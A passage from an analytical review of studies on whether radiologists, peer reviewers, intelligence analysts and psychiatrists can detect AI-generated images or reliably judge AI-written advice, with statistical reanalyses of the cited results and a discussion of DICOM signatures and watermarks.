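Editing a real scan is particularly effective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions. For half, the models worked from a text description alone; for the rest, they also received a real X-ray of a healthy person and had to add the disease. Four radiologists judged these images one at a time, mixed with 320 real X-rays of patients with the same conditions.

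The table compares the results with those of Cronshaw and Williams. The $d'$ values are rough because they come from averages over all the readers.

| Synthetic images | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, several scan types (Cronshaw and Williams) | 75.0% | 16.6% | 1.6 |
| Newer models, text only (Wang and colleagues) | 56.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Newer models, editing a real X-ray (Wang and colleagues) | 34.0% | 7.6% | 1.0 |

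The lower hit rate, 56% compared with 75%, may only mean that these radiologists were more reluctant to flag anything, since they also made fewer false alarms. The fall from 56% to 34%, however, shows that the edited X-rays were harder to recognise, because the same readers judged both kinds of fake against the same real X-rays. The radiologists caught only 30% of the X-rays edited by OpenAI's model, the lowest rate for any model.

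Fake scans of a collapsed lung were the easiest to catch, at 55%, and those of pneumonia were the hardest, at 39%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty reproducing the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Knowing a disease can therefore help people spot fakes when a generator draws that disease badly.

The radiologist with the least experience, four years, caught 15 of the 320 X-rays that OpenAI's model had edited. The one with 20 years caught 130, and the other two caught 95 and 146. This is some evidence that experience matters, but a single cautious reader could produce the same pattern, and the survey of 182 radiologists is stronger evidence.

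The researchers then showed each radiologist the edited X-rays they had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same condition. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time when OpenAI's model had made it and 84% of the time when Google's had, where guessing would give 50%. So the fakes were visibly different, but the radiologists had missed the differences without a real image for comparison. Doctors in hospitals rarely have a matching real image, and nobody tells them that exactly one of two scans is fake.

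Fakes are also presumably much rarer in hospitals than in this test, where they made up 80% of the images. If one X-ray in a thousand were fake, then at the overall hit rate of 45% and false alarm rate of 7.6%, only about one in 170 flagged X-rays would be fake.

### Peer reviewers and forged results

Forged images can also mislead scientists. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper after discovering that someone had manipulated a clinical image with AI (AIhub, *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI*, 2026). *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether peer reviewers could catch such forgeries.

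The team took 52 images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains, and the others showed tumours that researchers had grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The team asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to change what each image appeared to prove, for example by keeping the background and reversing the trend in a protein. This took five to ten attempts on average, with failures discarded, and required no editing skill beyond writing the requests.

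The judges were 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years of experience, who regularly reviewed papers and knew these kinds of images well. Their average accuracy was 50.5%. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the authentic images, so a flag gave no information about whether an image was forged. Individual hit rates and false alarm rates varied widely, but accuracy varied much less, which means the judges differed mainly in how readily they flagged images.

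The result applies only to forgeries that looked good enough to keep. This is a fair test of the danger, since a dishonest scientist would also keep the best attempt, but it does not measure how often an attempt succeeds. The study also covers only two kinds of image. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a similar result for microscope images, which 250 scientists judged with 40 to 51% accuracy.

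Software did somewhat better. The best of three commercial detectors, AI or Not, had a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen authentic image. The figure for the second was 73%, and the third was no better than chance. Luo and colleagues consider even the best score too low for a journal to rely on.

They recommend that journals require the original, uncropped images and check the data stored with each file, such as the time and the camera. They also want reviewers to look for biological impossibilities instead of editing marks. Looking for impossibilities would make better use of what reviewers know, but the study did not test this approach, and its reviewers already had that knowledge when they scored 50.5%.

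### What signatures and watermarks can prove

Tordjman and colleagues would prefer hospitals to record an image's origin when they take it. RSNA describes a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist and attached automatically when the image is taken, and an invisible watermark that embeds ownership or identity data in the image. Wang and colleagues also call for signatures and watermarks.

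DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports signatures. They work as follows:

1. The scanner's software puts the pixel data through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. In practice, changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint.
2. The software encrypts the fingerprint with a private key and stores the result in the file as the signature.
3. Whoever receives the file computes the fingerprint again, decrypts the stored one with the matching public key, and compares the two.

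Under NEMA's standard *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022), a matching "creator" signature shows that nobody has altered the pixels since the file was created. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also provides for an "authorization" signature, which shows that the pixels are the ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image.

If a hacker adds a tumour to a signed scan in a hospital's archive, the fingerprints will no longer match, however realistic the tumour looks. But if the hacker gets a fake into the scanner's software before the scan is signed, the scanner will sign the fake. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, and a scan of the wrong patient can still have a valid signature.

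It also matters whose key signs the image, since a program that generates X-rays could sign its own output. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the key for a creator signature is typically part of the software's configuration, so the signature identifies a system and not the technologist whom RSNA wants to link to the image. The 2026 edition still permits MD5 and SHA-1, old hash functions for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. A forger who prepared such a pair could have the harmless file signed and then swap in the other.

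Harmless changes also break a signature. Wang and colleagues cropped their scans and saved them in another format, so a signature on the original files would not match the copies. A journal that wanted to check signatures would therefore need the original files.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. A well-designed one survives cropping and compression, so it can remain when a signature no longer matches. A hospital's watermark is evidence that the image came from that hospital, but it doesn't prove that the image is unaltered, because a pattern that survives compression may also survive if someone adds a small tumour. An AI company's watermark is evidence that its generator made or edited the image. In either case, someone may have copied the pattern from another image. Forgers can also try to remove a watermark, or use a generator that doesn't add one.

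An image with no signature could be a fake or simply a real scan from a machine that doesn't sign. How suspicious we should be depends on how many real scans have signatures. Write $p$ for the share of all images that are fake and $s$ for the share of real images that are signed, and assume that no fake has a valid signature. Then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

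If one image in a thousand is fake and half of real images are signed, an unsigned image has a 0.2% chance of being fake. If 99% of real images are signed, the chance rises to about 9%, and if 99.9% are signed, it rises to 50%. The same reasoning applies to images without a hospital's watermark.

Signing was optional in the 2022 edition of the DICOM standard, even for software that supported creator signatures. An older article, Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, quotes an expert who complained that manufacturers had not implemented most of the standard's security features and who wanted software to warn users when a signature was missing. If only half of real scans were signed, the other half would trigger that warning.

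## Photographs: intelligence analysts before and after training

Radiologists learn almost entirely from real scans, so they might do better if they were also shown fakes. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on 32 US government intelligence analysts, using pictures of people. A convincing fake can have quick consequences in intelligence work. The researchers cite a case from December 2025, when someone posted an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services.

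### Half an hour of slides

Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online presentation, and judged 40 more. The images came from a set of 47 real photographs and 50 images generated with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Nearly all formed pairs, such as a real astronaut and a generated one, but the analysts saw them one at a time. The analysts took 27 seconds per image on average and gave 2,544 verdicts in total.

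The presentation showed 50 AI-made images, with their flaws pointed out, and seven real ones. The real images had oddities too, such as compression marks and uneven focus, which were meant to teach analysts that an oddity doesn't prove an image is AI-made. The presenter also warned them against relying on any single cue.

The researchers split the test images into two sets. One group of analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. This counterbalanced within-subject design compares each analyst's own scores before and after training, and uses each set equally often at both stages.

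According to the paper, training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7), while the estimated gain on fakes was about 4 points (−5.8 to 13.8). Kamali and colleagues conclude that the training helped mainly by making analysts less likely to suspect real photographs. That would be a welcome change from earlier courses, such as one they cite on faces, by Chen and colleagues, which raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

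### What the nine points measure

I think this conclusion is wrong, because the 9 and the 14.2 don't measure the effect of training.

Suppose that untrained analysts score $a$ on set A and $b$ on set B, and that training adds $t$ to either score. The group that starts with set A goes from $a$ to $b + t$, and the other group goes from $b$ to $a + t$. Their changes are therefore

$$\Delta_{AB} = t - (a - b), \qquad \Delta_{BA} = t + (a - b)$$

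The average of the two changes is $t$, the effect of training. The paper instead reports the difference between them (the "interaction" in its regression). The effect of training cancels out of this difference, leaving $2(a-b)$, twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

Fortunately, the paper's regression table contains everything needed to work out the four scores for each kind of image.

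| | Set A, untrained | Set A, trained | Set B, untrained | Set B, trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI-made images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

Set A was easier than set B by 4 points before training and 5 points after, which add up to the reported 9. For real photographs, the differences were 6 and 8 points, a total of 14.

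Other results in the paper fit the smaller gains. It reports a 39.8-point gain on portraits from a baseline of 69.3%, which would put accuracy at an impossible 109%. Its signal detection analysis, which does average over the two groups, found that $d'$ rose by 0.36 and $c$ moved by −0.12, a slight shift towards "AI-made" that could be chance. Gains of 3 and 8 points produce almost exactly those values, whereas gains of 14 and 4 points would have raised $d'$ by about 0.59 and moved $c$ towards "real". Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) repeats the paper's claim that accuracy reached 82% after training, but the two groups scored about 73% and 78%.

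The training probably helped, by about 5.5 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 9). The gain was about 8 points on fakes (3 to 13) and about 3 on real photographs (−4 to 10). The analysts got better at catching fakes, apparently without becoming more suspicious of real photographs. This is still a better result than the course on faces produced.

If one image in ten were AI-made, about 19% of an untrained analyst's flags would be right, compared with about 22% of a trained analyst's. With the gains the paper reports, training would have raised that share from about 21% to 33%.

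Even the 5.5 points may be slightly too high. Every analyst received the training, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of practice on the first 40 images. Five of the test images also appeared in the slides, which could account for a point or two.

Before the training, the analysts did no better than the general public, who had scored about 75% on the larger collection these images came from. Experience in digital forensics, the technical examination of files and images, may have helped a little. Analysts with no forensics experience averaged 63% and those with some averaged about 74%, but each group had only around ten people.

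### The flaws that training teaches people to find

The slides grew out of earlier work by the same group. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ran a public website where anyone could guess whether an image was real. They collected 749,828 verdicts from 50,444 people. The main phase, with 450 generated images and 149 real ones, accounts for 539,749 verdicts. The rest include verdicts on images that the team added or dropped during the study.

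The researchers sorted visible errors into five kinds and looked for these errors in the 218 generated images that participants had judged correctly less than 80% of the time. They also used a language model to sort the participants' comments.

| Kind of error | Examples | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, a neck that is too long | 51% | 61% |
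| Stylistic | Waxy skin, lighting like a film still | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket, garbled lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions, a wrong reflection | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimsuits at a funeral, uniforms with mismatched flags | 6% | 4% |

People mostly looked at bodies, while the most common errors in the difficult images were in objects. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because people also commented on easy images with glaring errors in the hands. Still, the comparison suggests that a course should teach people to check objects. After their training, the analysts made more precise comments, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually", and mentioned functional errors somewhat more often and anatomy somewhat less.

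Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, after the researchers excluded images that almost everyone got right. Three things affected their accuracy.

The first was the type of scene. Generated portraits were the hardest to recognise, with 72.7% identified, probably because a single face against a blurred background gives the generator few chances to make mistakes. Full-body pictures (77.2%) and posed groups (76.2%) were easier. Candid group pictures, the most complex kind, were only slightly easier than portraits, at 73.4%, although the paper describes accuracy as rising with complexity.

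Longer viewing also helped. Accuracy on both real and generated images rose from about 72% after one second to 77% after five. By 20 seconds it had reached 82% on generated images but had not risen further on real ones. Groh, who worked on both studies and trained the analysts, explains in Kellogg Insight that one clear flaw can settle that an image is fake, but a real image can only show an absence of flaws. Extra time may therefore help viewers spot a flaw such as the slack guitar string, but it can't give them proof that a photograph is real.

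The third factor was how the images were selected. The team made over 3,000 and kept those that didn't look fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images, ran each prompt at least 11 more times and tested all 482 results. The chosen image was harder to recognise as fake than 84% of the new versions. For chosen images that people had judged correctly only 30 to 50% of the time, accuracy on the new versions was 31 percentage points higher. Some of that gap would appear without any skill in choosing, because the researchers grouped the images by how well they had already fooled people. But a forger can also pick the best of a dozen attempts, so a test on unselected images will overstate how well judges would do against a forger.

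### Five minutes of training on faces

Portraits offer the fewest faults that people can be trained to spot. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a much shorter course on detecting generated portraits, lasting about five minutes. Their 664 participants included 283 "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to remember and match faces. Participants saw six generated faces with their faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then judged ten faces and learned after each whether they had been right.

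When faces appeared one at a time, untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes and trained ones caught 64%. Ordinary participants caught 31% without training and 51% with it. The trained and untrained participants were different people, so practice on the test itself can't explain the higher scores.

Training improved both groups' scores, but only super-recognisers could tell the faces apart afterwards. Untrained ordinary participants were worse than chance ($d'$ of −0.49) because they called real faces fake more often than generated ones. Generators tend to produce average-looking faces, which people tend to find convincing. Training brought these participants up to chance ($d'$ of −0.07), partly by making them readier to say "not real" about any face. The average $d'$ and $c$ imply that their false alarm rate rose from roughly 46% to 52%. For super-recognisers, it stayed at about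 37% while $d'$ rose from 0.02 to 0.74.

Gray and colleagues also ran a version in which participants saw a real face and a fake one together and had to pick the fake. Being more suspicious of faces in general can't raise scores in this version, because one of the two is always fake. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Ordinary participants scored 42% without training and 48% with it, still no better than chance.

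All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3, which belongs to an older family of generators than the diffusion models that the analysts faced. The researchers chose the six training faces for their visible faults, and they note that the method depends on such faults. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the result in its title for newer faces, which were made with ChatGPT and DALL·E.

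### How cues age

Visual cues for spotting AI-generated images can quickly lose their value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that US adults recognised images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*). The decline came from general improvement in the models, not from tuning against these viewers. The participants were not trained judges, so the figures don't show how far a trained analyst's accuracy would fall.

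Other tests of the public are hard to compare directly because accuracy depends so much on the choice of images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy across about 287,000 verdicts. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found 54%, but its 120 images were deliberately difficult. Its participants improved little with repeated attempts, which suggests that practice was not a large part of the analysts' gain.

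The anatomical cues seem to be disappearing first. In July 2026, CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* quoted an expert who said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely gone. These were the flaws people mentioned most often in 2024.

One response is to teach cues that depend less on a particular model's mistakes. Dawel and colleagues at the Australian National University trained people to look at six overall qualities of a face, as Macdonald (2026) describes in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that participants' ability to spot generated faces almost doubled, and that some approached perfect accuracy.

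These cues may well outlast errors such as crooked teeth, because they come from how a generator learns what is typical of millions of faces. But they are only tendencies, and a forger can avoid them by asking for a plain, lopsided face, or by generating twenty and keeping the oddest. Real people can also be symmetrical and attractive, especially in retouched portraits, so a judge who relies on these qualities risks mistaking real photographs for generated ones.

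### How often to renew the training

No one has measured how long the analysts' gain lasted, since Kamali and colleagues tested them only on the day of the training. Epoch AI's figures allow a crude estimate. The public's success rate fell by 17 points between the early Midjourney models of 2022 and those released since 2025. That is five or six points a year, about as much as the half-hour session added. If trained judges' success rate falls equally fast, a year of progress in image generators would cancel the benefit of one session.

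That makes a yearly course a reasonable minimum, but it would be better to hold one whenever a major new generator is released. Someone would first have to find out which flaws the new generator still has and update the course to match. Eventually there may be too few flaws left to teach.

A test of how long training lasts would have to distinguish analysts forgetting what they learned from what they learned going out of date. Researchers could test everyone, train a random half, and randomly assign people to a second test on the same day, after three months or after a year. Each second test would mix unseen images from the generators covered in the course, images from the newest generators, and real photographs. If the trained group's advantage shrank on the old generators' images, people would have forgotten the course, and a refresher might restore the advantage. If the advantage held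 on those images but was smaller on the newest ones, the course would need rewriting. The untrained half's scores would show how much harder the new images were for everybody.

The new images should include some that a person picked as the best of many attempts, for the reason the 2025 experiment showed. Researchers should also report hits and false alarms separately, because outdated training could be worse than none. An analyst who still looks for waxy skin after generators have stopped producing it will miss fakes and flag real portraits that have been retouched.

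With 32 analysts, the margin of error on the 5.5-point gain was about 3 points either way. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the gain had halved between two dates would need around 175 analysts on each date, even if all of them received the training.

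## Advice and teaching: experts who disagree about quality

Kamali and colleagues could mark the intelligence analysts' verdicts right or wrong because each picture came from either a camera or a generator. Researchers can't mark a psychiatrist's opinion of a chatbot's advice right or wrong, but they can check whether several psychiatrists rate the same advice similarly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) did this with three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and found very little agreement.

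### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The team wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. The messages covered ten ways a bad answer could do harm, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, reinforcing hallucinations or punishing behaviour that comes with ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each gave 90 answers.

Rater A treated children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience, Rater B treated adults and had 13, and Rater C treated both and had eight. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

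For marks like these, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in the marks that belongs to the answers and not to the raters:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Suppose one rater marks three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another marks them 3, 4 and 5. The answers' average marks are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The raters' own averages are 2 and 4, which have a variance of 2. There is no other variation in the marks, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The raters rank the answers identically, but one is much stricter. Two equally strict raters who ranked the answers differently could have an equally low ICC.

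By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. All eight factors fell in the poor range.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
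| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

"Boundaries" covers whether an answer makes the chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Differences between the answers accounted for less than 9% of the variation in these marks. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Differences in the raters' strictness account for about two thirds of the variation, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and distributions. Without those differences the ICC would still be only about 0.25, so the raters also disagreed about which answers were better.

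Jafari and colleagues go further and conclude that when one rater scored boundaries high, the others systematically scored low. They base this on a negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.203), another measure of agreement beyond chance. But alpha also turns negative when raters' averages are far enough apart. The researchers also point out that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave a 2 to 89% of the other answers too, so Rater A's mark was of little use in predicting Rater C's.

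### Why suicide and self-harm divided them

On answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, ratings differed from the three raters' average by a mean of 0.598 points. The figure was 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of the ten categories. According to the paper's abstract, raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was higher, at 0.602. Still, seven of the ten answers with the most disagreement were about suicide or self-harm.

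Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how firmly a chatbot should tell a user what to do. Urging a user to call a crisis line may save a life, but a cold or generic reply may make the user close the chat. The right choice depends on the user, whom the raters had to imagine, and Rater B remarked that two raters might imagine different people.

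HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical questions and answers, provides some support for this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree about an answer, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

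Clinicians may find it easier to agree on the level of suicide risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three clinicians sorted 20 online posts into four risk levels and agreed almost perfectly (kappas of 0.94 to 0.96, using a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements). Twenty posts is a small sample, but the result suggests that the psychiatrists disagreed mostly about how a chatbot should respond.

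Part of the gap between suicide and ADHD may come from the scale. A 1 for severity of harm means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Hardly any answer about ADHD could get that score, so the raters had less room to differ on ADHD. The gap is also only 0.14 points, and it compares one of the highest categories with the lowest.

### Noisy judges or different standards

Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. If the psychiatrists were simply inconsistent, those figures would be about equal. The two raters applied different standards for boundaries, either of which a sensible psychiatrist could hold. In an interview after the ratings, Rater C explained that they gave high marks for boundaries only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to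 be therapy and suggested professional help.

One argument for Rater C's consistency is mistaken, though. Jafari and colleagues say that Rater C found the answers both the most harmful and the least helpful, but they read the harm scales backwards. A 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so Rater C thought the answers were safer than the other raters did, but short on empathy and disclaimers. That view is also coherent, but it differs from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

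The rubric probably made the disagreement worse. A score of 2 for boundaries meant that an answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. An answer that had no disclaimer but stayed within its role fitted neither description. Rater C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the fact that they stayed within the role.

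A more specific form can raise agreement a lot. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians check 90 simulated conversations against 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists overall. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

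Raters can use a form like this to establish whether a disclaimer is present, but whoever wrote the form has already decided for them whether a chatbot should give one.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because to agree, someone would have to give up a clinical philosophy. The evidence favours different standards over noise as the explanation for disagreement about boundaries, but less strongly for the other factors. Nobody rated an answer twice, so we can't tell how much a rater's marks would change from one day to the next. Each outlook was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so we can't separate the outlook from personal habit. In HealthBench, where 186 physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts, the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation.

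### What averaging does

If the disagreement is noise, averaging is the right remedy. The reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For boundaries, averaging three raters' scores raises reliability from 0.087 to 0.22, and reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists. That would be expensive, but the average would be closer to the right score.

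If raters hold different standards, enlarging the panel brings its average score closer to the average opinion of the people recruited. A 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C average to 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in a mildly overbearing answer, even if neither rater saw such an answer.

The effect also depends on how a developer uses the average. Rater C gave nearly every answer the same mark, so Raters A and B would largely decide which answers ranked highest. A model trained on that ranking would learn little about Rater C's standard. If the developer instead accepted only answers that averaged at least 3.5, Rater C would have close to a veto, because marks of 4, 4 and 2 average 3.33.

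### Can judges explain their own verdicts?

The case for different standards relies partly on what the psychiatrists said afterwards, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. In four cases, Wu used the next page to present the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it.

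In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the worker raised no objection when explaining the choice. One worker had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

That example is not typical, since only 21% of the explanations defended something in the swapped answer. Another 34.5% matched the answer the worker had chosen, 35.5% were too vague to match either, and 9% pointed out the swap. Some workers may have noticed without saying so, since 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The workers were also not experts, and they couldn't compare the two answers again because the page showed only one.

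The experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of how someone reached a verdict, though it doesn't show that the workers' original choices were wrong or random. Rater C's standard has better support, because the 332 identical marks came before the interview. The cues that radiologists and readers of AI-written articles named as the basis for their verdicts call for more caution. Changing a cue and seeing whether the verdict changes is a better test of whether the cue mattered than asking the person who gave the verdict.

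### Planted errors

Where no gold label exists, a tester can create one by planting errors. Even if nobody knows exactly how good a lesson is, a tester who deliberately makes part of an assessment wrong knows where the error is and can count how many people notice it.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They had told participants that the system could be wrong, but not about these changes. After screening, 26 of the planted errors remained.

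The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, where an objection is an agreement rating of 1 or 2. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.7, so they had some ability to tell correct scores from wrong ones but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible mark into the highest or the reverse.

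These errors should also have been fairly easy to spot, because Dong and colleagues had excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video or where the experts had no clear consensus. The experts had also already scored the same videos. Natural errors can be harder to spot. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation, while the AI system caught the mistake.

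The experts revised only 21% of their scores when the system's score was a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. That is sometimes the right response, because an expert who had already scored a video correctly had no reason to change that score after seeing a bad one from the AI. But a workflow that keeps only the final scores would not record the expert's objection.

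Seeing the AI's scores also made the experts agree more with each other, raising alpha from 0.38 to 0.50 on the unaltered items. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the system helps, and the experts' scores did move closer to the reference scores. But twelve experts who all see the same score may also move towards it when it is wrong.

### How much experts agree elsewhere

Agreement is also low outside psychiatry. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI work with a human expert's, both unlabelled, and took over an hour per comparison on average. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Graders who chose at random would agree 50 to 56% of the time, depending on how often they called ties.

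*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on remote work, reports 57% agreement when evaluators could choose either of two pieces of work or call a tie. The last column below gives a rough estimate for the first three rows and Krippendorff's alpha for the rest.

| What people judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | 0.35 to 0.42 |
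| Two pieces of remote work (*Remote Labor Index*) | 57% | 0.36 |
| Medical answers, one criterion at a time (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 78% | 0.36 |
| Teaching videos, before AI help (Dong and colleagues) | not given | 0.38 |
| Mental health answers (Jafari and colleagues) | not given | 0.15 |
| Conversations about suicide, 30-item form (Bentley and colleagues) | 83% | 0.77 |

How much experts agree also depends on the generator. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, and HealthBench's physicians agreed most about clearly good or bad answers. As models improve, more of their work will fall into the range where experts disagree.

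### What a generator can learn from a divided panel

Companies train models on ratings like these, and a model can learn only what the ratings have in common. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, $M = G + \varepsilon$, a panel's approval $M$ is real quality $G$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. Here the error comes partly from habits that all the raters share, such as a liking for tidy layout, and partly from each rater's own standard and noise. A larger panel reduces only the second part. The ICC can't separate shared habits from quality, because both count as variation between answers. Where experts disagree about what good work is, much of what they all still reward may be habit.

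None of these studies trained a generator on its panel's ratings, but the psychiatrists' ratings suggest what such a generator would learn first. The psychiatrists agreed most about active listening and actionability. An answer could earn a 4 for active listening by repeating the user's concerns and asking clarifying questions, and a 4 for actionability by listing several specific steps with brief reasons and some realistic encouragement. A chatbot can do all of that in every reply. The ratings don't measure whether the user then seeks help or gets better, which becomes clear only weeks or months later.

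## Social media posts and literary fiction: the same judges before and after fine-tuning

Russell and colleagues tested their five readers on AI articles altered to seem more human, but they did not fine-tune the model that wrote them. Two other studies from 2025 kept the judging task the same and fine-tuned the generator. In one, crowd workers guessed whether a person or an AI had written short social media posts, and fine-tuning lowered their accuracy almost to chance. In the other, writers with graduate training compared AI imitations of well-known authors with human imitations. They strongly preferred the human texts until the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books. The writers then chose the AI text in 74% of style comparisons and 58% of quality comparisons.

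### Short posts and crowd workers

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, studied how easily someone could fake public support for a cause online. They gathered 11,000 posts from X on subjects such as Brexit and abortion, all from before March 2022, when few posts would have been AI-made. They had GPT-4o write posts that took the same positions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 unrelated posts to make it sound like an ordinary user, which cost about $26, and had this version write posts too. They did not tune it against any judge or detector.

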